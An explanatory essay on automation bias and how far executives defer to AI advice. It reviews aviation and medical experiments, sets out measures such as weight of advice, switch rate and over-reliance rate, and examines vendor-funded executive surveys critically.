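# How far executives defer to AI recommendations, and what that implies for public office

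## What automation bias, deference and override mean

Deference to AI means adopting an AI system's recommendation in place of one's own judgment. Psychologists began studying this in the 1990s, looking at how pilots used cockpit computers, and medical researchers followed. Since 2025, survey firms have also asked company executives about it, with conflicting results. It also matters outside business, because ministers, military commanders and heads of government can consult the same kind of system.

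In a typical case, the head of a retail chain plans to open twenty shops abroad. She gives an AI system the plan, the sales figures and the market research, and asks for an assessment. The system recommends against opening and gives reasons in fluent prose. She can drop the plan, go ahead anyway, or look into it further before she decides.

The reasons may be weaker than they sound. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four commercial language models (programs that generate text) company figures in which two things went together but nothing showed that one caused the other. The models avoided drawing a causal conclusion in 91.7 to 100% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when asked for practical business advice on the same figures. A one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships restored their caution in 71.4 to 100%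 of cases. So our executive could have uncovered the weakness by asking one more question. Okumura tested only the models, so the study doesn't show whether executives do ask.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The term comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center as flying became more automated. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in high-technology cockpits and traced certain errors to the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot who hears no alarm might take the silence as proof that nothing is wrong and stop looking at the instruments.

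The shortcut can produce two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite that information. The retail executive makes this error if she drops a sound plan on advice that her own sales figures would have shown to be wrong. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. She makes this error if the system approves the plan without mentioning a new import duty and she never looks for one.

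In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka described an experiment that produced both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, which involved keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching a set of gauges and pressing a button whenever they passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by glancing at the gauges or the map.

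Even so, students who used the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those who worked without it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, found much the same pattern in research on computer systems that advise doctors. Most studies report better performance overall, and often overlook the new errors that the systems introduce. Counting only those errors is a poor way to judge whether a person should use the system.

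Skitka also tested remedies by running the simulation again with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did prompting students to "verify" each instruction, or training that told them they must. Training that explained the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. The results suggest that a second person is less of a safeguard than one might assume, though the participants were students at a simulator, and a chief executive's staff or a minister's advisers may still help.

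In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military on why people fail to check automated advice. According to Okumura's summary, they distinguished complacency (relying on the advice) from bias (adopting it without independent verification) and explained both by how people divide their attention. People verify least when they have a lot else to attend to. This may also apply to busy executives, though the review did not concern them.

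### Trust, deference and error

Everyday talk of "trusting AI" does not distinguish between trust, deference and automation bias. Trust is a person's belief about how reliable the system is. Deference is taking the system's recommendation over one's own judgment. Automation bias is a tendency to err by relying on the system more than the evidence warrants.

People's trust in an aid can differ from how they act on its advice, as Skitka's students showed. On average, they believed the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A survey of their trust would have found them rather sceptical, so stated trust, meaning what people say about trusting AI, needs to be kept separate from what they do with its advice.

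Deference also differs from agreement. If the retail executive already had doubts about the foreign shops and the system confirms them, she follows the advice without giving up her own judgment. A manager who accepts nine recommendations out of ten may have deferred to the system or may have already agreed with it. We can't tell which without knowing what the manager would have decided alone.

Whether deference was a mistake depends on the advice. The executive's choice has four possible results:

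| | The AI is right: the shops would fail | The AI is wrong: the shops would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows the advice** | She avoids a loss | She gives up a good plan (over-reliance) |
| **She overrides the advice** | She opens shops that fail (under-reliance) | She opens shops that succeed |

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong (the top-right cell of the four), and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right (the bottom-left cell). People worry much less about under-reliance.

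We can therefore learn little from a high rate of deference until we know how good the advice is. Suppose the system judges nine plans in ten correctly and the executive, on her own, judges six. She will make one mistake in ten if she always defers and four if she never does. Unless she can tell which recommendation is wrong, deferring is sensible and her one mistake is no sign of bias. Skitka's students could have told, because the gauges in front of them were always right.

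The table leaves out errors of omission, because when a system makes no recommendation there is nothing to follow or override. Outside the laboratory, it can also be very hard to know which column a case belongs in. If the executive drops her plan, the shops never open and nobody learns how they would have done. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting tasks with known answers, but these tend to be simpler than the decisions that reach a chief executive or a cabinet.

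### Two opposite meanings of "override"

Writers on AI use the word "override" in two opposite senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can mean that a human overrides the AI, as when a doctor sees the computer's suggestion, disagrees and does something else, or that the AI overrides the human. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, uses the second sense when it describes an accurate human judgment "overridden by erroneous system output". A survey of executives for the software company SAP similarly applies the word to people who would set aside their own decision on AI advice. A reader who saw only the headline "executives override" could take it to mean the reverse of what the respondents said.

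From here on, "override" refers only to a human rejecting or changing an AI output. A "reversal toward AI" is a human dropping a planned decision because the AI advised otherwise. The retail executive makes a reversal toward AI if she cancels her shops on the system's advice, and overrides it if she opens them anyway.

In research on advice, algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good advice from a human, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight than the same advice from a human. Both terms describe the weight given to one source relative to another, so they don't indicate whether the person gave either source the right weight.

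### Automation bias with current AI tools

Most of the early evidence concerns alarms and autopilots, which issue short instructions about narrow tasks, whereas a chatbot can argue for its recommendations on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". It cites evidence from medical diagnosis and everyday writing, including a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions toward those it suggested. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the problem as especially serious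 in national security and military operations.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate automation bias with a randomised experiment involving 2,784 participants. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Their summary is accurate, but the experiment's results are more mixed than it suggests.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited US residents through an online platform for paid research tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, without AI, to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

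The extra work made people accept more of the wrong figures but reject fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%, but it did not differ once Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. In the table above, the extra work moved mistakes from the under-reliance cell to the over-reliance cell and left the total about the same. If the researchers had counted only uncorrected AI errors, they would have concluded that the extra work was simply harmful.

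Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who viewed it favourably let more errors through, and sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had attitude scores for fewer than half the participants. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, but it was only 75 pence. Nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so the effect of early experience remains unsettled.

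Participants caught 82% of the errors that were just a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. The Safety Report leaves out this result, which may be the most informative one for senior decision-makers. People can override wrong advice only if they can see that it is wrong, and executives and ministers often seek advice on the subjects they know least about.

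Experts may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had tested specialists on tasks suited to their field, whereas many of the nine had tested online workers on questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. The survey's explanation is that those workers had little reason to check the AI's advice.

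Automation bias affects even radiologists, who have every reason to check an AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated.

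Rosbach and colleagues found a far lower figure using a stricter definition. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a set of images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate that they could see. The study counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned a correct first answer, and the rate was about 7%. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

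## How deference to AI is measured

The pathologists' 7% and the radiologists' much larger drop in accuracy come from different ways of counting, so we can't compare them directly. Surveys of executives measure something else. Researchers have five main ways to study whether people defer to AI. They can ask people whether they trust it, ask what they would do if it disagreed with them, ask what they have done in the past, watch them decide before and after seeing its advice, or examine records of real decisions with known outcomes. These methods are listed roughly from weakest evidence to strongest.

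### Asking people

Trust is the easiest thing to ask people about, and their answers are somewhat related to their behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

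*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a weaker link between trust in AI and deference to it. Participants approved or rejected an expert's opinion, discussed it with an AI and then decided again. Depending on the version of the experiment, 38 to 44% switched from approval to rejection. The researchers measured several kinds of trust, but only belief in the AI's competence helped predict the final decision, and only slightly.

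Trust and reliance can even go in opposite directions. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. According to the study, trust depended on how competent they thought a source was, while reliance depended more on how comfortable they felt asking it. A chief executive might likewise distrust a chatbot but still use it to avoid showing her board that she is unsure.

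High trust does not imply poor judgment. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that we would also need to know whether a person's trust changes with evidence about how well the system performs.

A hypothetical question, such as "would you change your decision if AI advised against it?", at least names an action, but respondents have to imagine both the decision and the advice. One executive may picture a small correction to a sales forecast and another a cancelled merger, yet a yes from either counts the same in the results.

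People's stated preferences can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found across two studies that people's preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice. Studies that asked people which forecasts they preferred and studies that watched them use advice had also found opposite effects of learning how earlier forecasts turned out. Harvey and De Baets, who examined this effect in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected that the difference in method might explain the contradiction.

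Even specialists can guess wrong about how people will behave. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked researchers in the field to predict the result of one of their experiments. The researchers expected participants to give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, but participants gave it more. Executives may predict their own behaviour better than those researchers predicted strangers', but we can't check this by asking them a hypothetical question.

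Asking "Have you ever changed a decision because of AI?" has the advantage of being about real events, but a "yes" could mean once a year or once a day. People may also remember a dramatic reversal but not the many times they routinely accepted a recommendation. They can't report errors of omission either. The retail executive, for example, won't recall the import duty she never looked for.

More detailed questionnaires help a little. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes one, tested on several large sets of responses, that sorts people's accounts of how they use AI into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. It still relies on people to notice and admit their own thoughtless use.

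### Recording a judgment before and after the advice

A better method is to have people decide, show them the advice and let them decide again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge, and the advisor can be a person or a machine.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. They then guessed again, and the accurate ones entered a draw for a $10 bonus.

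When the judgments are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the retail executive expects a new shop to serve 100 customers a day. The AI forecasts 140, and she revises her estimate to 130. Her estimate was 40 below the AI's and she raised it by 30, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In the photograph experiment, the average weight was 0.45 for advice from the supposed algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people.

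If the adviser is a randomly chosen person, the judge will generally be most accurate by giving the advice a weight of 0.5, which averages the two estimates. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the adviser's estimate. The right weight for an AI depends on how much better or worse it is than the person using it, so a weight of 0.75 does not by itself show too much deference. Our executive should have moved further if the shop ends up serving 140 customers a day, but hardly at all if it serves 105.

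The formula can also mislead in several ways:

- It has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. The advice may still have made the person more confident.
- It exaggerates small movements when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the executive starts at 100, sees 101 and ends at 103, her weight of advice is 3.
- An average hides differences between people. A figure of 0.5 could mean that everyone met the AI halfway, or that half ignored it and half copied it.
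- It turns negative when someone moves away from the advice, and exceeds 1 when someone moves past it. Many researchers change these values to 0 and 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues warn, can hide how strongly people reacted.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the ordinary formula that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides how far the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice, so it ignores the direction of the movement. If an executive starts at 100, sees the AI recommend 140 and drops to 90, the ordinary formula gives −0.25, which correctly shows that she moved away. The variant gives 10/60, or about 0.17, which looks like a small step towards the advice.

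### Agreement and the switch rate

Many decisions are a choice between options, so there is no distance to measure. For these, researchers use the switch rate:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the AI / decisions in which the first judgment differed from the AI's

Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions. Her first judgment matches the AI's recommendation in 70 of them and differs in 30. After seeing the recommendations, she switches to the AI's recommendation in 10 of those 30, so her switch rate is 33%. Her final decisions match the AI's recommendations in 80 cases, but she had already reached the same answer herself in 70 of them.

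*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Agreement is therefore not the same as reliance, because a person can agree with the AI after reaching the same answer independently.

Definitions of the switch rate vary, so it helps to check what a study has divided by. The formula above follows *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, instead describes the rate as a share of all decisions, which would give our manager 10%.

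Both versions require researchers to record a person's first judgment before she sees the advice. Someone who already knows what the AI recommends can't reliably say what she would have thought without it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review recorded this first judgment. Researchers can also compare people who have an AI with people who don't, as Skitka did with her students. That shows the AI's average effect, but it doesn't identify the decisions in which a particular person deferred.

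Asking people to record a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation may itself make them defer less. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and they can decide more accurately when they form a view first. An executive who opens the AI's summary before reading anything else may therefore defer more than these experiments suggest.

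### Why an acceptance rate can't reveal automation bias

The switch rate leaves out whether the AI was right. To find out whether people follow it at the right times, we need two more rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, an aircraft-identification experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call over-reliance "automation bias" and under-reliance "algorithm aversion". We need to measure both because reducing one can increase the other. For example, a person who rejects every AI recommendation has an over-reliance rate of zero but also rejects all the correct recommendations.

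Two hypothetical executives, Anna and Ben, each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Anna follows the AI in those 80 cases and rejects its advice in the other 20. Ben also follows it 80% of the time, but regardless of whether it is right, so he follows 64 of the 80 right recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The last column adds someone who always follows the AI.

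| | Anna | Ben | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 0 | 32 | 20 |

Anna makes no errors, while Ben makes 32 because he follows 16 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 right ones. Yet both accept 80% of the AI's recommendations, so a company that tracked only acceptance rates could not tell them apart.

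Ben's overrides made his decisions worse, even though they gave the impression of human oversight. He would have made only 20 errors if he had never overridden the AI. Sixteen of his errors came from following wrong advice, which taken alone would suggest that he relied on the AI too much.

Guo and colleagues developed their framework to deal with this kind of contradiction. Under it, the type of mistake Ben made depends on whether he had the information to tell good advice from bad. If he didn't, he should have followed the AI every time, so he relied on it too little. If he did, as Anna's results suggest, he followed it about as often as he should have but in the wrong cases. They call the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss".

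These problems need different remedies. Telling Ben how accurate the AI is overall might help him decide how often to follow it. To pick the right cases, he may need clearer information about each one, or a stronger incentive to study it.

### Negative consultations

The over-reliance rate can overstate how often people defer to AI. If someone had already reached the same wrong answer as the AI, the rate counts them as having followed bad advice, although they would have made the error anyway. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by counting only decisions in which the person's first judgment differed from the AI's.

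Goddard and colleagues used the term "negative consultation" for the clearest case of deference, in which a person first makes a correct judgment and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. The case is clear because the person had already reached the right answer before seeing the AI's.

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often pathologists made a negative consultation, meaning that they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumour cells, because one kind of DNA test requires at least that share. Suppose the true share was 40%. A pathologist who first said 30%, saw an AI estimate of 15% and changed her answer to 20% had made a negative consultation. The rate was about 7%, in line with the 6 to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

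However, the 7% is a share of all the assessments that pathologists made with the AI's help, including those in which the AI was right and a negative consultation was impossible. Suppose a manager makes another 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is wrong in 20 of them. In ten of those 20, her first answer is right, but she switches to the AI's answer in seven. In the other ten, her first answer is wrong, like the AI's, and she keeps it. Her seven negative consultations are 7% of all her decisions, but 70% of those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. She ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 17 of the 20 cases, so her over-reliance rate is 85%.

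The radiologists' figures in the earlier mammogram experiment covered only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, so the pathologists' much lower figure doesn't necessarily mean they were better at resisting bad advice.

Counting negative consultations also doesn't show how serious they are. When Rosbach and colleagues put the pathologists under time pressure, negative consultations did not become more common, but the errors in them became larger. And because the pathologists made their first estimates at least two weeks before the ones they made with AI, some may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. A comparison group that made both estimates without AI would show how often that happens.

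### Records of real overrides

Logs of actual decisions avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment because they record people doing their own jobs, with their usual workload and real consequences for mistakes. If a log contains the AI's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome, we can estimate how often people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Without the outcomes, we can calculate only an override rate, which doesn't show whether people were right to reject the advice.

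Logs are the strongest evidence of how people behave at work, but they are weaker than experiments in other respects. If a log doesn't record the person's first judgment, researchers can't tell deference from agreement. A log may also show the result of only the option the person chose. For example, a shop that never opens has no sales to record. An organisation could solve the first problem by having managers enter their own decision before they see the software's recommendation, but the second is much harder to solve.

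### How participants and tasks affect the results

Even a good measure gives different results depending on who takes part and what they have to do. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or online workers. Seven used a simulated AI, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when getting the answer right is worth the effort.

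The 2025 survey of explainable-AI studies attributed its conflicting results to differences of this kind. Of the nine studies that found automation bias, five recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to complete small tasks, where they earn more by working quickly. Two others tested people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but on tasks outside their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining studies gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias.

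This explanation is plausible, but the survey compared a small number of studies that differed in many other ways, and it did not test experts and online workers on the same task. The mammogram experiment also shows that specialists can follow bad advice in their own field.

The type of task also matters. The survey distinguishes between establishing facts about the present, when most of the relevant data is available, and predicting the future from incomplete data. Most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, which are harder. People also tend to rely on AI more when the evidence is mixed than when the answer is obvious.

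Many of the decisions that reach a chief executive depend on predictions from mixed evidence, such as whether twenty foreign shops will succeed. Executives have more expertise and more at stake than online workers, which should make them more careful, but people rely on AI most for this sort of question. We can't learn from experiments with online workers whether the expertise and stakes matter more than the type of question.

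## Surveys in which executives say they defer to AI

Most claims that executives defer to AI rest on four surveys. SAP, Confluent and WalkMe, which all sell business software, paid for three of them. Charter, a workplace research and media company, ran the fourth. All four rely on what people say about themselves, so they can't show whether executives follow AI advice in practice, or whether the advice is any good. The Charter and WalkMe surveys let us compare leaders' answers with those of ordinary employees.

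Earlier surveys by software companies asked executives about their trouble with decisions. Deloitte, the consulting firm, cites Oracle's 2023 study "The Decision Dilemma", in which 85% of business leaders regretted or questioned decisions they had made, and 72% said the volume of data and their lack of trust in it had stopped them from making any decision. In Confluent's *Quick Thinking* (2024), 86% of 200 UK business leaders said they had to decide faster than ever, and 61% said they frequently made snap decisions. These answers suggest that many leaders already felt unsure or rushed, though they concern data and speed rather than AI advice.

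### Dropping a planned decision

SAP asked executives about the situation our retail executive is in, where an AI advises against a plan she has already made. Its pollster, Wakefield Research, emailed chief executives, finance chiefs and others of that rank at US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and 300 of them answered online in December 2024. SAP gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, which is too small for a sample of 300.

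SAP's press release *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* reports that 44% of executives "would override a decision they had already planned to make based on AI insights". SAP's one-page summary, *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), says they trust AI "to override a decision they were planning to make". The first wording describes an executive who changes her mind in response to AI insights, while the second could also describe one who lets the AI cancel her plan. Neither specifies how important the decision is.

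The press made the result sound stronger. Lazarus (2025), in *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice*, wrote that 44% of executives defer to the technology's reasoning over their own insights, although the executives had only said that they would.

SAP's respondents were much more willing to take advice from AI than to let it decide for them. While 74% had more confidence in AI's advice than in advice from people close to them, only 38% would trust it to make business decisions for them. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a similar but smaller gap in a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries for the software company SAS. About three-quarters trusted generative AI, but only 66% trusted AI agents, which can act with less supervision.

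It isn't clear who those "people close to them" were, because the press release says "family and friends" and the summary says "colleagues and friends". An executive could reasonably prefer a chatbot to a relative for advice on foreign shops, but it would be more surprising if she preferred it to her own head of international sales.

According to eWeek, 85% of board members favoured AI's advice over that of colleagues or friends, compared with 58% of executives who did not sit on a board. For those two figures to average the headline 74%, about six in ten respondents must have been board members. A sample with fewer board members would probably have produced a lower headline figure.

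A further 55% said they worked at firms where AI-driven insights had replaced traditional decision-making or frequently bypassed it, and this was more common at firms with revenue of $5 billion or more. SAP combined "replaced" and "bypassed" in one result, so we can't tell how many firms had replaced traditional decision-making. The question was also about the firm rather than the respondent, so an executive could truthfully answer yes because her logistics department lets software set delivery routes, even if she never consults AI herself.

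Jared Coyle, SAP North America's chief AI officer, told Lazarus that executives trust AI because it can analyse far more information about a company than a friend or colleague could. He also said that for key strategic decisions, AI would have to make almost no factual errors, so most leaders go back to data they trust and keep a person involved. If he is right, many of the 44% may have had smaller decisions in mind. SAP also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its press release ends by recommending an SAP product that prepares company data for use by AI.

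### Using AI for most decisions

Confluent, which sells software that moves data between a business's systems in real time, asked leaders about their current habits instead of a hypothetical choice. The research agency 3Gem surveyed 200 owners, founders, chief executives and other top leaders of private-sector UK firms in the second half of 2025. *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, Confluent's press release, reports that 62% of them said they use AI to make most of their decisions.

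Using AI to make a decision can mean many things, so the figure does not necessarily show deference on a large scale. A managing director who asks a chatbot to summarise a market report before she decides could truthfully say that she used AI. According to the web page for Confluent's full report, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, 59% of the same leaders still frequently rely on gut instinct. The two figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the leaders must have said both, and for them AI had not replaced instinct.

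The result closest to deference is that 70% of the leaders second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. But people can second-guess themselves without giving way. If our retail executive hears that the AI recommends against her shops and goes back to her sales figures, she is second-guessing herself, but she is also checking the evidence, which Skitka's students failed to do when they ignored their gauges. We would need the leaders' switch rate to know whether they deferred.

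Some leaders may want reassurance more than advice. Sim reports in *Have AI Tools Become Executives New Sounding Boards* that 83% felt less stressed when AI backed them up. A leader who asks a chatbot to confirm a decision she has already made isn't deferring to the chatbot, but she may become overconfident.

The answers about colleagues are more worrying. Some 46% said they now relied more on AI than on their colleagues' advice, and 65% said that decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI. Colleagues often know things that nobody has written down, such as why the company's last foreign shop closed. A leader who stops asking them loses both that knowledge and one way of finding out that the AI is wrong. These are leaders' impressions, though, and their colleagues might describe the change differently.

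Leaders also reported using AI to guide sensitive decisions, including workforce matters such as hiring and firing (27%) and managing people (25%). Forty-seven percent had used it to decide whether to use AI.

The rest of the results clearly reflect Confluent's commercial interest. Some 91% of the leaders said they would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data, which Confluent's software supplies. *UK leaders back data streaming engineers for faster AI* (Salivio, 2026) reports from the same survey that 94% agreed that every data-driven organisation should employ data-streaming engineers. Agreement that high is surprising for such a specialised job, and the leaders may also have agreed readily with other statements, including those about AI.

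ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by GWI, a market-research company. Of the UK business leaders surveyed, 56% had acted on AI output in a major decision and later found that the output was wrong or misleading. Of all these results, this comes closest to measuring over-reliance, because it includes how the advice turned out. It still doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's mind, since some of these leaders may have been planning the same decision anyway. It also doesn't show how often AI output led to good decisions.

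### Leaders compared with ordinary employees

SAP and Confluent surveyed only leaders, so their results can't show whether seniority has anything to do with trust in AI. Charter surveyed several ranks at once. In August 2026 it questioned 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, a report for the news site Axios, gives the share of each group that trusted AI more than their own judgment:

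- 32.8% of the 503 executives, a group that included vice presidents, owners and founders
- 34.8% of the 1,547 managers
- 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors, who manage nobody

Many headlines reported that executives in this survey were twice as likely as individual contributors to put AI's judgment above their own, which is true, but two-thirds of executives did not do so. Managers were at least as trusting as executives, and the two-point difference between them is small enough to be chance, so the survey's main divide was between people who manage others and people who don't.

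Peck points out that Charter measured how much executives say they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice on important decisions. Skitka's students showed how far stated trust and behavior can differ.

Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that 81% of executives in Charter's survey said they always or usually fact-checked AI's output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Both can be true because checking prevents a mistake only if the person acts on what she finds, and an executive in a hurry might notice a doubtful figure and present it to the board anyway. The ratio doesn't show how common this is, since it would fit 33% of executives and 10% of workers, or 3.3% and 1%.

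Executives were also more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, gave Batchelder the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, although she knows the context and has spent weeks on the work. He is using the chatbot to challenge her judgment rather than his own. None of the surveys measured how often this happens, but it could matter a great deal when the person asking the chatbot outranks the person who knows the subject.

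WalkMe, an SAP company that sells software to guide employees through other software, found a far larger gap than Charter did. In the first quarter of 2026, a research agency surveyed 3,750 people online for WalkMe in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The respondents were 1,700 senior leaders, from heads of function up to chief executives, and 2,050 office and hybrid workers. WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), reported that 61% of executives trusted AI for "complex, business-critical decisions", compared with 9% of workers.

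The full report, WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), describes the same two figures differently. It reports that 61% of executives trust AI for "complex work" and that 9% of workers trust it enough to use it for "high-impact work". Complex work, such as reconciling two long spreadsheets, may have little impact, so some of the 52-point gap may come from the wording.

The choice of respondents probably widened the gap as well. The leaders were responsible for their organisations' technology, including decisions about AI investment, so many were judging something they had chosen and paid for. Many of the workers had little experience of AI, and a third had not used it. But even if all of the 9% came from the two-thirds who had used it, they would make up only about 13% of users, so non-users can't account for most of the difference.

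About 88% of the leaders in WalkMe's survey were also confident that employees had adequate tools, while only 21% of workers fully agreed. WalkMe sells help with using software, so it benefits from finding a wide gap between leaders and workers, which is the problem it offers to solve.

### Why leaders might trust AI more than their staff do

Elliott has suggested several reasons of his own for the gap in Charter's results. He thinks the biggest may be pressure, because executives have to answer many questions quickly and AI lets them appear knowledgeable at short notice. Confluent's results confirm that leaders feel this pressure. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 92% of the leaders said senior decisions had sped up over the past three years, and 62% said there wasn't enough time to analyse the data before a decision was due. Some 59% thought their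 colleagues' use of AI had raised expectations of fast decisions, so AI may be adding to the pressure it relieves. But Confluent's results include no comparison with staff, and they don't show whether the most hurried leaders rely on AI the most.

Elliott also says that AI is good at summaries and general answers, which are much of what a leader needs, while staff deal with specific problems where its mistakes are easier to see. He told Peck about technology executives who use AI to build a prototype over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product, without appreciating how much harder that is.

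Two of WalkMe's findings fit this explanation. Among workers who had abandoned an approved tool, 30% said that it hadn't understood their task. Executives also knew little about the software in use around them, estimating on average that their organisations had 21 AI-powered tools, while WalkMe counted an average of 80 in its monitoring data from more than 60 organisations. The comparison is rough because the executives may not have worked at those organisations, and it doesn't establish that the executives who knew least about the tools trusted AI the most.

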